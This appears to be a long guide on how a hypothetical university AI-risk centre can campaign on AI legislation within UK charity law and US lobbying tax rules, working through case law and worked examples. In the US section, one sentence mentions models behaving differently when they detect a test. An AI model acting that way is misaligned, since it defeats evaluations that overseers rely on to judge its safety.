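Campaign groups often ask centres to join an alliance. Joining is cheaper than campaigning alone but gives a centre less control. Charities may form lobbying coalitions, including with organisations that are not charities. Disability charities did so before Parliament passed the Disability Discrimination Acts of 1995 and 2005.

The Charity Commission doesn't expect every action of a large alliance to fit every member's purposes. A member should ask whether joining will probably help its own purposes and whether the expense and risks are justified. If the alliance takes up something the charity can't support, the charity may need to distance itself or withdraw for a time. The charity must also make sure that the alliance spends the charity's contribution only on the charity's own purposes. If Larkfield joined a coalition for better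 incident reporting that later called for a ban on superintelligence, the university would need a way to remove its logo from the coalition's website quickly. It should pay for a named event or publication rather than contribute to a general fund.

Campaigns aimed at private companies are not political activity, so the limits on such activity would not apply if Larkfield publicly urged an AI developer to let independent researchers test its models. The trustees would still have to show that the campaign served the university's purposes and was worth the money. Asking for access to models would easily meet both tests, but asking a company to stop training them would raise the same difficulty as supporting a pause bill. If Larkfield asked a minister to compel the company to act, that would be political activity.

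### A Cambridge centre in Parliament

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has gone much further than giving evidence to Parliament. In 2017 it helped to set up an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest, and outside organisations often supply the staff. University involvement is not unusual. A project at SOAS University of London is the secretariat for another group, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intergenerational Inquiry APPG*, which also notes that all-party groups have no official status in Parliament.

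Accounts of the Cambridge centre's role differ. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with drawing governments' attention to existential risk, and states that the centre's researchers created the group with MPs and peers. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), written by the group's own staff, states that Cambridge students set it up with the centre's support. The centre announced at the time that it had "supported the formation" of the group and would provide its secretariat. The Framework is a national assessment that affects universities' funding and rewards research for its effects outside academia. The university therefore had a reason to claim as much credit as it could, so the more modest account is probably nearer the truth.

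The group began with a recommendation in an academic paper by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, and two co-authors. Its first officers were two Labour MPs, a Conservative MP and Lord Rees, a co-founder of the centre who sits in the Lords without a party. The centre hosted the secretariat in the first year, and from 2019 one of its researchers acted as liaison. The university also says the centre's researchers advised on drafting a Future Generations Bill led by the crossbench peer Lord Bird.

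In March 2019 a paid secretariat took over, with money from two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the 13 months to June 2021 it cost about £63,500 and, by its own rough estimate, spent 35% of its time on campaigns, mostly for the bill. Brian and Hilton say the group was "not a lobby group" because it supported parliamentarians of all parties. If a charity had done the same work, campaigning for the bill would have counted as political activity under CC9, whether or not it was called lobbying and even with all parties involved.

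Cambridge's trustees would have to justify only what the university did itself. Hosting a cross-party secretariat that grew out of published research is fairly easy to defend. Helping to draft a bill is harder, though the bill included some of the paper's recommendations. Others funded the later campaign, but it was not completely separate from the university. Two of the secretariat's staff wrote a paper on government risk management as research affiliates of the centre, then launched it through the group. *About the Secretariat*, on the APPG for Future Generations' website, names the think tank Centre for Policy Foresight as the secretariat's provider and lists both of its directors as affiliates of the Cambridge centre too.

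The group's history is also useful evidence on the question of success. Lord Bird's bill did not become law. Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025), later reviewed the group's work in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. He found more results from narrower work on how the government assesses extreme risks, and thought that more specific requests might have achieved more. He was reviewing his own work, but he criticised some of it. The group lost its registration in March 2024, after a family emergency forced its only full-time organiser to stop work, and was running events again by November 2025. A centre that plans to support such a group should decide at the start how long it will do so and who takes over.

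### How likely is enforcement?

Regulators rarely punish charities for campaigning. The Charity Commission states in CC9 that it had upheld very few complaints about political activity in the previous five years, although that sentence seems to date from an edition of about 2008. It does not generally get involved when people simply disagree with a charity's position, and in 2026 it said it would not let complainants "weaponise" charities' legitimate work. When it finds a breach, it usually gives advice. Trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds may have to repay them.

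For most English universities, a case would first have to go through the Office for Students. In the main published study of the subject, *Regulation of universities as charities*, Synge (2021), a law academic at Exeter, criticised the Office's record and compared it with that of the Higher Education Funding Council for England, which did the job until 2018. The council reviewed universities every five years, with site visits, and required them to publish their trustees' names and their constitution on a web page, explain how their activities served their charitable purposes, and report serious incidents. The Office for Students dropped the requirements for the web page and the explanation, and narrowed the reporting duty to events that might affect matters such as a university's business model or registration. Synge concluded that the Office for Students barely deserved to be called an "information-gatherer".

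The older system was not especially vigilant either. The council investigated the University of Bath in 2017 over executive pay and conflicts of interest because of a whistleblower's disclosure, not its own monitoring, and it did not ask the Charity Commission to open an inquiry. When the Office for Students later looked into De Montfort University, it also treated the problem as a matter of governance, not charity law. Synge would prefer to end the exemption and have every university register with the Commission.

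Her evidence is limited because it is five years old and she was arguing for reform. It also covers only pay, accounts and fundraising, and gives no example of a university in trouble over political activity, perhaps because universities behave well or because nobody is checking. Either way, Larkfield is more likely to hear from a hostile MP or journalist than from a regulator, and both will first ask for the decision and the reasons for it.

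### Scotland

CC9 does not apply in Scotland, where the main statute is the Charities and Trustee Investment (Scotland) Act 2005. Under that Act, a body can't be a charity if it is a political party or has the purpose of advancing one, but there is no matching ban on the purpose of changing the law. A Scottish charity's purposes must still be on a statutory list or similar to something on it, and the charity must provide public benefit. "Securing a ban on superintelligence" is not on the list, though an applicant might try to present it as a way of saving lives.

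Tax law removes much of the difference, because the Finance Act 2010 applies the English definition of a charitable purpose to tax reliefs across the UK. A Scottish body that existed to change the law might therefore be registered as a charity in Scotland but not qualify for relief from income tax or corporation tax.

This makes little difference to a campaign by a Scottish university, whose purposes are already educational. Its trustees must act in the charity's interests and seek to ensure that it acts consistently with its purposes. They therefore face the same hard question about AI legislation as trustees in England and can sensibly follow the same steps. The practical difference is that the Scottish charity regulator can open an inquiry into a university without waiting for a request.

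## Telling research and teaching from political promotion in the UK

Trustees can make a considered decision about a campaign only if someone recognises it as one. Research and teaching usually go through other channels. A committee approves a new module because its reading list and assessment are sound, and a centre publishes a report once the author has finished it, perhaps without anyone asking whether the work is political. A report or course can be political if its real aim is to win support for a change in the law. The university then can't treat it as research or education, and the trustees have to justify it as political activity, using the steps in CC9, or stop paying for it.

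English judges developed the distinction between education and political promotion in disputes over whether whole organisations could be charities. None of the cases below concerned a university research centre, and a university is unlikely to lose its charitable status over one module. The reasoning still matters for individual activities, because a university may spend money only on its own purposes, and a course that merely promotes a cause does not advance education.

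### Why courts will not judge a change in the law

The National Anti-Vivisection Society wanted Parliament to ban all experiments on living animals and to repeal the Cruelty to Animals Act 1876, which allowed painful experiments under licence. A judge ruled in 1895 that societies like it were charities, and the Society kept that status for more than five decades (Radan 2013, *Antivivisection and Charity*). It lost its charitable status in a dispute over tax on about £2,900 of investment income.

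After taking extensive evidence, the tax commissioners who first heard the case found that animal experiments had produced much of modern medical knowledge and many valuable cures, and that a ban would seriously obstruct further progress. They allowed the Society's claim only because they felt bound by the 1895 ruling, and would otherwise have called its object "gravely injurious" to the public. In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (Viscount Simon, Lord Wright and colleagues, 1947), the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the Society by four to one. Lawyers usually date the case to 1948, when the official law reports printed it.

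The Lords gave two grounds, that the Society's main object was political and that the loss to medical research outweighed any moral good that might come from ending the experiments. On the political point, Lord Parker had already said in 1917 that a court "has no means of judging" whether a change in the law would benefit the public. Lord Wright and Lord Simonds added that a court must decide every case on the assumption that the law is right as it stands.

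Amnesty International ran into the same rule in *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1981). In 1977, its British trustees set up a trust to relieve prisoners of conscience and their families, try to secure prisoners' release, work to abolish torture and inhuman punishment, and carry out and publish research on human rights. The Charity Commission refused to register the trust, and the trustees went to court.

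Mr Justice Slade agreed with the Commission. Nobody objected to relieving prisoners' hardship, but he thought freeing prisoners would mainly mean putting moral pressure on foreign governments. He reasoned that an English court could not judge whether a foreign government's change of policy would be beneficial, considering all its "local and international" consequences. His list of political purposes, which included changing a foreign country's law or policy, is still the basis of the modern definition.

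His treatment of the research clauses matters most to an AI risk centre. According to *Case Comment* (1983), a note on the judgment in the Canadian journal *The Philanthropist*, he accepted that the research and publishing purposes would have been educational, and so charitable, if they had stood alone. In this trust they supported the campaigns for release and abolition, and the whole trust failed. Research that would be charitable on its own can therefore be treated as political when it supports a campaign.

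A research centre has no trust deed, so an investigator would look at other documents to judge its purpose. A grant application in which Larkfield promised to "build the case for a pause" would suggest a political purpose, even if the resulting report was scholarly. So would an email asking a researcher to have something ready for Sobel's next speech.

### What makes research charitable

Slade also restated three conditions for a trust to count as charitable research. The subject must be useful to study, the researchers must intend to pass on what they learn, and the work must benefit the public or a sufficiently important section of it. He made these conditions easy to meet, since courts will readily assume that researchers mean to publish, and the people who benefit need not be students or have a teacher.

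Universities find these conditions easy to meet. In its *Analysis of the law underpinning The Advancement of Education for the Public Benefit* (2008), the Charity Commission concluded that academic research under a reputable university can cover practically any subject. The Commission's guide for universities, *Research by Higher Education Institutions*, adds that research can benefit the public even if it does not prove its hypothesis. The guide names the Office for Students' predecessor as regulator, but the change of regulator does not affect the conditions, which come from court decisions.

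Charity law allows researchers to study whether the law should change. A court will not decide whether a pause in AI training would be good for the public, but a university can pay people to investigate how much risk a pause would remove, what it would cost and whether other countries would follow. The difficulty arises only when the researchers stop trying to answer such questions and promote a position instead.

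If an AI developer pays Larkfield to test its models and keeps the right to suppress the results, the work may fail the condition on publication. The Charity Commission warns that research under many such contracts will not be charitable, and the university then has to treat it as trading.

### When teaching becomes persuasion

In *Southwood v Attorney-General* (2000), the Court of Appeal considered teaching that took a political answer for granted. Peter Southwood and a fellow trustee ran the Project of Demilitarisation (Prodem). Its stated object was to educate the public about militarism and disarmament, and its aims included questioning new forms of Western militarism and proposing policies to move resources from military to civilian use.

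The Charity Commission refused to register a trust whose trustees meant to teach the public their own views on militarism, disarmament and the need to curtail NATO, and two courts upheld the refusal. According to *Charity* (2000), the Law Gazette's report of the appeal, the judges could not tell whether demilitarisation was a better route to peace than other policies, and thought that trying to decide would usurp the role of government.

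According to the Charity Commission's legal analysis, the Court of Appeal accepted that an educational body may start from the premise that peace is preferable to war, and may even try to "create a public sentiment" in favour of peace. Hardly anyone disputes that premise, but Prodem's purpose was political because it also included promoting unilateral disarmament, a controversial means of reaching peace.

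Earlier judges had been stricter. In 1949 Mr Justice Vaisey dismissed a trust linked to the Labour Party's views on education as "political propaganda masquerading" as education. In *Re Bushnell*, reported in 1975, a man had left money to spread his theory of socialised medicine. The judge objected that the man had not wanted to give people neutral information and let them choose.

Offering some educational lectures does not make a political centre charitable. Sheridan (1980), in *Charitable Causes, Political Causes and Involvement*, describes a mansion given to the Conservative Party as an educational centre. Some of the lectures there were educational, but the trust was not charitable because the centre's business was political propaganda.

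Discussing a political question can be charitable. In *Re Koeppler* (1986), the Court of Appeal upheld a gift to Wilton Park, which ran private conferences where politicians, civil servants, academics, industrialists and journalists argued about international affairs. Slade, by then an appeal judge, distinguished it from the Amnesty trust he had rejected. Although the conferences touched on politics, he saw them as genuine attempts to find and spread the truth, not to change any government's policy. According to the summary in *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts*, they aimed to widen participants' understanding through an exchange of views, much as a university seminar does. Larkfield could therefore bring officials, company staff and campaigners together for two days to argue about a treaty on AI training. It would find it harder to defend a workshop where the same people planned how to get such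 a treaty adopted.

Southwood is a rough guide for courses on AI risk. The view that a catastrophe caused by AI would be terrible, and that people should try to prevent one, is as uncontroversial as the preference for peace. A government halt to training is a disputed means, like disarmament. But while everyone knows that wars happen, experts disagree about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe at all, so a lecturer who treats one as imminent has taken a side before reaching policy. Ordinary good teaching avoids this by having students read the sceptics' arguments as well as the warnings and learn how weak some of the evidence is on both sides.

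### Four signs of promotion

*The Advancement of Education for the Public Benefit* is the Charity Commission's fullest practical account of how to tell education from political promotion. Under this guidance, education need not be value-free, but on controversial issues it should let people make up their own minds. That means presenting information in a balanced way, relating the arguments to the evidence, and drawing only conclusions based on evidence and analysis. Raising awareness of an issue to build support for a campaign is not education. The Commission presents this as its interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree. The guidance applies only to England and Wales, but a Scottish university with educational purposes has to answer much the same question about a course.

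The Commission allows education to reach conclusions but says that trying to persuade people of specific conclusions is not education. These positions are in some tension, because most academics who publish a conclusion hope to persuade someone. The cases suggest a way to resolve this. Judges looked at what the work was for from the beginning and were much less concerned with whether it ended in an opinion. Four signs help to show that purpose, though no judge has set them out as a checklist and none settles the matter alone.

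The most important question is whether the findings could have changed the recommendation. Researchers at an AI risk centre will usually have views already, but they can still do honest work. Before starting the licensing report, Larkfield's team could write down what would lead them to advise against licensing, such as finding that regulators of nuclear plants and medicines caught few serious problems that companies' own checks had missed. If nobody on the team can think of any such result, the report is advocacy rather than research.

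The next sign is whether the work reports findings that count against its conclusion, which readers can check for themselves. Balance does not require equal space for every opinion, but a study that favours licensing should address delays to useful products, costs that fall hardest on small firms, and the possibility that established companies will influence the regulator. Leaving these out makes a report look like advocacy even if every sentence in it is true.

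Full publication matters because passing on knowledge is one of the conditions for charitable research. Readers can't test the recommendations in a summary that leaves out the method. Publishing in full is harder in AI safety, where a paper may describe how to make a model do something dangerous. The Charity Commission takes a broad view of what counts as adequate publication and asks that the university's approach be justifiable in the circumstances. A centre can reasonably withhold harmful technical details if it records why, but it can't use the same reason to withhold results that weaken its case.

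A launch seminar on a report's findings is part of publishing them, but an invitation that asks guests to urge their MP to vote for a bill is political activity. The report may still be sound research, with a political launch that needs its own approval. But if the centre planned the campaign first and commissioned the report to support it, the research begins to resemble the clauses that failed in Amnesty's trust. US tax law has its own rule, with an exception for nonpartisan analysis.

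A centre may publish a study that took two years in the same week that an MP introduces a bill on the same subject, and outsiders may suspect that the centre wrote the study to support the bill. A project plan dated before the bill existed is good evidence against this, so it is worth keeping dated records.

### Three AI policy examples

Suppose a Larkfield lecturer proposes a module called "Why AI Training Must Pause". The reading list consists of open letters, warnings from scientists and a guide to lobbying. For the final assessment, students write to their MP in favour of a pause. The module is close to Prodem because it assumes that one disputed policy is right and teaches students to promote it. The university should not approve it as it stands.

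The lecturer could easily fix this by changing the title to "Should AI Training Pause?", adding the best arguments against a pause, and letting students write a policy memo for either side, marked by the same criteria. She could still tell the class that she favours a pause and explain why, as long as students who disagree with her can still get a first. Academic freedom protects her in putting forward controversial opinions, and students learn from watching an expert defend a position.

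A study that recommends a pause in AI training is still research if the researchers set out their method beforehand, compared a pause with licensing, compulsory testing and no new rules, reported that a pause might simply move training abroad, and published everything. The Charity Commission expressly accepts conclusions that rest on evidence, and a university does not have to suppress a finding because a politician might use it.

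The recommendation is still the weakest part because it doesn't follow from evidence alone. The authors also have to decide how much risk is tolerable and how to weigh it against lost benefits, such as delayed medical discoveries. It would help to make that judgement explicit. "A government that wants to cut this risk quickly has no better option than a pause" is easier to defend as a research finding than "the government must pause AI training now". The press release should attribute the recommendation to the authors, not to Larkfield.

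The same signs apply to narrower AI policy. For example, a university centre in Cambridge might audit the police's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people in a public place with a list of wanted people, and end by calling for a ban. If the centre chose its legal and ethical standards before looking at the police's records, and a force could have passed, the conclusion was open. The audit would then be good evidence that a force had failed those standards.

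The audit alone cannot justify a ban. A failed audit supports the demand that police stop using the technology until they comply with existing law, which counts as campaigning under CC9. Calling for a new law to ban the technology, even for forces that meet every standard, is political activity. The centre may have good reasons for wanting such a law, perhaps that no safeguard could work in practice, but the report has to argue for that separately. Larkfield could use the same method. By auditing whether developers meet their legal duties to publish safety protocols, it could criticise companies strongly without calling for a change in the law.

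### Does the rule favour existing law?

Critics have objected to the political purposes rule for decades, mainly arguing that a court that refuses to judge changes in the law ends up protecting existing law. For example, Lord Wright observed that societies for scientific research would generally be charities, so scientists who experimented on animals could use charitable money while people who wanted to outlaw the experiments could not. The same could happen with AI, because a university that trains engineers to build larger models is advancing education, while a body founded to stop anyone from building them has a political purpose.

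Sheridan thought the official reasons for the rule were poor. He argued that few people are better qualified than judges to assess whether a change in the law would benefit the public. He called the idea that judges must treat the law as right "a rather elementary game with words", because a judge can apply a law without believing it is perfect. That idea makes even less sense for foreign law. As *Case Comment* points out, an English court would not contradict itself by finding that another country should stop executing people without trial, but Slade applied the rule to foreign governments too.

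Courts have not always followed the rule's logic. In 1947 the House of Lords weighed the arguments for and against animal experiments and came to a clear conclusion. Mr Justice Lewison (2008) noticed this when he had to decide whether the Performing and Captive Animals Defence League, which wanted to ban performing animals, was a charity. He thought Lord Parker's claim that courts have no means of judging might be "too dogmatic".

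He still ruled against the League, for a reason he found more persuasive. Parliament has the constitutional job of deciding whether the law needs to change, and judges who approved trusts for changing it would be trespassing on that job. This is the best defence of the rule, and it is stronger for AI than it was for animal experiments, where the tax commissioners regarded the evidence they heard as conclusive. A judge asked to weigh a pause in AI training in a tax appeal would have to compare delayed benefits with a danger whose size experts dispute, while allowing for what rival countries might do.

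Opposing a change in the law is also a political purpose, so a body founded to keep AI unregulated would not qualify as a charity either. The rule's defenders can cite this, but it answers little of the complaint. Companies that benefit from the present law can carry on without a charity to defend it, whereas people who want a ban have to persuade Parliament.

The rule leaves a good deal of room for advocacy. Lord Parker himself said that everyone is free to promote a change in the law by lawful means. A body that fails the test loses charitable status and its tax advantages, and charities may still campaign for new laws to further their purposes. The boundary can also move. The Charity Commission once regarded promoting human rights as a political purpose but now accepts it as charitable, a change it links to the Human Rights Act 1998. A trust like Amnesty's would have a better chance of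 charitable status today, at least for the parts that press governments to respect rights they have already recognised.

None of these replies explains why a court has to choose between sides. Judges could treat well-informed public argument as a benefit in itself, whoever turned out to be right, and leave the decision to Parliament. Radan, writing about Australia, questioned whether the 1947 decision should still be good law there. In England, Lewison had "no doubt" that the principle remains, so a centre director who finds the critics convincing can argue for reform but can't use their arguments as a defence to a complaint. The bias also restricts a university less than it restricts a campaign group. Larkfield can't have a ban on superintelligence as its purpose, but its researchers can spend years examining whether there should be one and publish their answer, even if it is yes.

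## Sorting and counting lobbying under US tax law

An English university has to connect each campaign to its charitable purposes, while American tax law focuses more on how much lobbying a university does. A private university may lobby for a bill as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities, and it can replace that vague limit with fixed spending limits by making an election under section 501(h) of the tax code. The director of the American Larkfield therefore has to work out which of the centre's communications count as lobbying, and then how much they cost.

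Treasury Regulation 56.4911-2, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, contains the detailed definitions. They apply only to charities that have made the election, which few large universities have reason to do. They are still the best place to start, because there are no equally precise definitions for other charities, and anything that counts as lobbying under the regulation will almost certainly count under the older test too.

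### Direct and grass-roots lobbying

A charity lobbies directly when it communicates with a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who may help to shape legislation, and the communication refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Messages to officials outside the legislature count only if their principal purpose is to influence legislation. If Larkfield asked White House staff to press Congress for a bill, that would be lobbying, but a meeting with the same staff about methods of testing models would not.

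Grass-roots lobbying is communication with the public that refers to specific legislation, expresses a view on it and encourages people to act. A charity encourages action if it tells readers to contact legislators, gives a legislator's address or telephone number, or supplies a petition, postcard or similar material for readers to send. It also encourages action if it names legislators who will vote on the bill and identifies them as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative or members of the committee considering it. Naming a bill's main sponsor simply to identify the bill does not count.

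A charity can therefore praise a pending bill in its newsletter and recommend that the legislature pass it, and this is not grass-roots lobbying unless the newsletter also encourages readers to act. In *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), which introduced the final rules, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) called its definition "very lenient" but kept it. A stricter draft in 1986 had drawn more than 10,000 written comments.

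"Specific" legislation includes both bills that have been introduced and definite proposals that the charity supports or opposes before anyone introduces them. In one of the regulation's examples, a group reports that State Z has passed a bill, argues that State A should do the same, and asks readers to write to their legislators. This counts as lobbying even though nobody has introduced such a bill in State A. Larkfield therefore can't avoid the rules by sending its bill letter between two Congresses, when the FRONTIER Act has lapsed and its successor has no number.

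A slogan is less likely to count as lobbying if the public doesn't associate it with a particular bill. In another example, a coupon for readers to send to their legislators said "I support a drug-free America". Several drug bills were pending, but the public did not associate the phrase with any of them, so the coupon was not lobbying. A Larkfield postcard reading "I support safe AI" would probably not count as lobbying, for the same reason. "Ban superintelligence" probably would, because the Sanders bill has almost that title.

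"Legislation" includes bills in Congress, the work of state legislatures and local councils, Senate votes on the President's nominees, and treaties that need the Senate's consent, from the moment the President's representative begins to negotiate. A campaign for an international limit on AI training could therefore become lobbying when treaty talks start. Voters act as the legislature in a ballot measure, so a leaflet that takes a side is direct lobbying even though it goes to the public.

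Executive agencies and courts are not legislative bodies under these definitions, so Larkfield can give the Federal Trade Commission its views on the proposed policy statement on AI, or send an agency draft rules for a law that has already passed, without counting any of the cost as lobbying. Lobbying registers use their own definitions of lobbying.

### What researchers may say without lobbying

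The exception that matters most to a research centre is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. A study can take a side on a pending bill and still count as nonpartisan if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form an independent opinion, but unsupported opinion does not qualify.

The regulation illustrates the difference with hypothetical studies of pesticides. A project that collects information only on the dangers of pesticides and supports bills to ban them does not qualify. A report that weighs the costs and benefits of leaving pesticides alone, controlling them and developing alternatives does qualify, even though it concludes that prompt legislation is necessary. A consultant's "fact sheet" that cites real experiments supporting tighter laws but omits those that don't support them does not qualify, even if everything in it is true.

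In one of the examples, a funder pays a university faculty member to study pesticides and write a book, takes no position itself and leaves the content to the author. The book argues against pending bills, but it includes the known disadvantages of pesticides and does not ask readers to do anything, so it qualifies. A Larkfield professor could write an equivalent book in favour of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act if it dealt fairly with the benefits of advanced AI and the drawbacks of stopping work on it.

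A centre may distribute its research through reports, conferences or the press, but it also may not direct the work only at people who are interested in one side. If Larkfield sent its study to pause campaigners and nobody else, it would risk losing the exception. A series can qualify as a whole even if its individual parts take sides, which helps a centre that runs podcasts or public lectures. In the regulation's example, two television programmes take opposite sides, and the series qualifies if both air in comparable slots within six months. It fails if the programme for the favoured side airs on Thursday at 8 p.m. and the other on Sunday at 7 a.m.

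A fair study that supports a Senate bill and lists undecided senators on the committee still qualifies for the exception, but it loses the exception if it also includes a request that readers write to those senators. Several charities asked the IRS to allow calls to action that were incidental to a serious study, and it refused. This rule is clearer than the English one, which depends a good deal on whether the researchers were really open to a different answer.

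Another exception covers technical advice that a governmental body or committee has requested in writing. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* explains the rule for private foundations, which also applies here. The request must come in the name of the body, not from an individual member, and the answer must be available to every member. The answer doesn't have to be balanced, and it can include opinions if the body asked for them or if they relate directly to the subject of the request. In the IRS's example, a congressional committee asks a foundation how it selects students for scholarships abroad, and the foundation may add its view on whether Congress should fund a similar programme.

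Discussing broad social and economic problems with legislators or the public also does not count as lobbying, even if bills on the same subject are pending, as long as the centre does not address the merits of a specific proposal or directly encourage people to act on legislation. Larkfield could brief congressional staff on how models behave differently when they detect a test without lobbying. If a staff member asked whether the FRONTIER Act would help and the director said yes, that part of the conversation would probably be lobbying.

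Direct lobbying also excludes a charity's communications with a legislature about possible legislative action on the charity's own existence, powers or tax-exempt status. This self-defense exception doesn't cover a bill that would merely affect the scope of the charity's future activities. Larkfield's best argument for campaigning in England was that access to frontier models would help its research, but that argument would not stop a letter supporting an access clause from counting as lobbying in the United States.

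### Advice at a governor's request

California has a recent example of invited advice. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to help the state work out how to govern frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, in June 2025, supported greater transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. The group did not argue for or against any particular bill. The law that Newsom signed three months later addresses many of the same topics.

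The technical advice exception might cover this work, but the governor's office may not be a "governmental body" for this purpose, and the governor's public announcement may not count as a written request. A university lending its staff to such a group should ask the governor's office to make the request by letter. The group probably didn't need the exception, because it took no view on specific legislation and its report set out evidence in the way that the research exception requires.

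The protection covers the advice but not everything its authors do afterwards. If one of them had written on university letterhead to urge state senators to pass the 2025 bill because it followed the group's recommendations, the letter would have been direct lobbying.

### How a finished report can become lobbying

A centre's own research can count as lobbying if the centre later uses it to lobby. The IRS wanted this rule to stop charities from producing a report that backs a bill, recording the cost as research, and then mailing the report out with a request to write to Congress. The rule has several limits because the IRS did not want it to cover genuine research.

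The rule applies only to material that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. If the centre later distributes that material with a direct request to act, the IRS considers the centre's primary purpose in preparing it. If that purpose was lobbying, the costs of preparing and distributing the material both count as grass-roots lobbying. Later use never makes the material count as direct lobbying.

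The centre can protect itself by distributing the report widely without the call to action, either before or at the same time as it sends the report out with one. If the report is a fair and balanced study, the IRS compares this distribution with the usual distribution of similar research. If the report is one-sided, the distribution without the call to action must be at least as wide as the lobbying one. A charity that sends a one-sided report to 50 people and then mails it to 10,000 with a call to action fails that test, and the IRS would look at all the other evidence of its purpose.

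A report's costs can count as lobbying only if they were paid less than six months before its first use in lobbying. Suppose Larkfield's licensing report endorses the Sanders bill by name and costs $60,000, of which the centre pays $45,000 in January and $15,000 in February. On 1 August it mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to write to Congress. At most $15,000 of the report's cost is then added to the cost of the mailing. If Larkfield had already sent the report to universities and newspapers and advertised it in its newsletter, as it does with its other studies, it would count only the letter, the copying and the postage.

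Campaign groups often use academic reports without asking. If an unrelated group attached a Larkfield report to its own petition, Larkfield would not have to count the report as lobbying unless there was clear and convincing evidence, including evidence of cooperation or collusion, that the centre had prepared it for lobbying. Emails planning a joint launch might provide that evidence.

### Classifying Larkfield's four proposals

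The licensing report can probably avoid counting as lobbying. It names no bill, but "Congress should require a licence to train frontier models" may be specific enough to count as a legislative proposal, especially while the Sanders bill is circulating. Larkfield should therefore rely on the research exception, and qualify for it by reporting what licensing would cost and where it has failed. It can then publish the report and send it to every member of Congress. A covering letter arguing for a licence would be a separate communication, and the centre should count it as direct lobbying.

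If the committee asks in writing for Larkfield's views, the submission and the director's answers count as technical advice, not lobbying, even where they criticise a bill. An emailed request from one senator's aide does not qualify. If Larkfield volunteers evidence opposing a pending bill, that is direct lobbying, but press coverage of the hearing does not make it grass-roots lobbying as well. Uninvited evidence that describes safety incidents and takes no view on specific legislation isn't lobbying.

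The bill letter is direct lobbying, and no exception applies. The write-in drive is grass-roots lobbying because the web page supports a named bill, provides a draft letter and helps readers find their representative. It would still be grass-roots lobbying if the page included an essay giving both sides.

Classifying these communications does not forbid any of them, but a charity counts its lobbying costs, including staff pay and a share of overheads. The letter might cost perhaps $1,500 for a day of the director's time and half a day of an assistant's. The write-in drive might cost $12,000 for design, staff time and the mailing. Whether those sums matter depends on which limit applies.

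### The "no substantial part" test

The default limit dates from 1934 and grew out of a dispute over birth control. In *Slee v. Commissioner* (1930), a federal appeals court refused a tax deduction for gifts to the American Birth Control League, which gave married women free medical care and also lobbied to repeal the laws against contraception. Judge Learned Hand wrote that such controversies must go on without public subsidy and that "the Treasury stands aside from them". He accepted that a scientific society might seek a change in the law as an incidental part of its work.

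Congress then wrote a limit into the tax code based on the amount of lobbying rather than the reason for it, as Kindell and Reilly explain in *Lobbying Issues*, an IRS training text from the 1990s. Senator David Reed, who seems to have sponsored the limit, wanted to stop tax relief for "selfish" donations to one pressure group, the National Economy League. He complained that the wording went much further than the committee had intended, and admitted that the drafters had faced "an impossible task".

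The meaning of "substantial" is still unsettled. The IRS considers all the facts, including how much money a charity spends on lobbying and how much time its paid staff and volunteers give to it. In *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (2012), Manny, a law professor at New York University, found that lawyers usually cite only four or five cases. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955), an appeals court held that less than 5% of an organisation's time and effort was insubstantial. In 1972, another appeals court declined to use a percentage. It upheld the loss of exemption of Christian Echoes National Ministry, a religious broadcaster, after balancing the group's political activities against its objectives and circumstances. Two years later, in *Haswell v. United States*, the Court of Claims considered both the share of spending that went to lobbying and the importance of lobbying to the organisation.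 Manny found no later decision on the question, and none of the cases she discusses involved a university.

Most tax practitioners think a charity can safely devote 3–5% of its overall activities to lobbying, according to *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), from the Alliance for Justice, which advises non-profits on advocacy. This cautious rule of thumb is based on a single old case, and the IRS has never endorsed it.

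### The 501(h) ceilings

In 1976 Congress offered an alternative, partly because small charities had avoided lobbying for fear of losing their exemption under such a vague test. A charity that elects the alternative is judged only on how much it spends on lobbying. It may spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its exempt-purpose spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million. No more than a quarter of its limit may go to grass-roots lobbying. Venable, a law firm, gives the same formula in *Lobbying* (2026), so Congress has left the maximum at $1 million for half a century.

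A non-profit with $5 million of exempt-purpose spending would have a lobbying ceiling of $400,000, made up of $225,000 ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000) on the first $1.5 million and $175,000 on the remaining $3.5 million. It could spend all of this on direct lobbying, but only $100,000 on grass-roots lobbying. At Larkfield's estimated prices, it could send more than 260 bill letters a year or run eight write-in drives.

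| Exempt-purpose spending | Total ceiling | Grass-roots ceiling | Total ceiling as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 | 15% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $6 billion | $1 million | $250,000 | 0.017% |

Exempt-purpose spending is close to a charity's ordinary budget for its work. It includes salaries, administration and lobbying, but excludes some costs, such as those of a separate fundraising unit. The charity makes the election on IRS Form 5768. It can file any time during the tax year, and the election covers that whole year and continues until the charity revokes it.

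Under the election, unpaid work by genuine volunteers doesn't count towards the limits because the charity spends nothing on it. Emails and web pages count for little because they cost very little. Manny concluded that a well-advised charity could lobby almost without limit, and that Congress might as well abolish the ceilings. Opponents reply, as Hand did, that taxpayers should not subsidise one side of a political argument. They add that groups wanting to lobby freely can become 501(c)(4) organisations. Manny answers that silence from charities also distorts the debate, because legislators then hear mostly from other interests.

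### Why a large university would avoid the election

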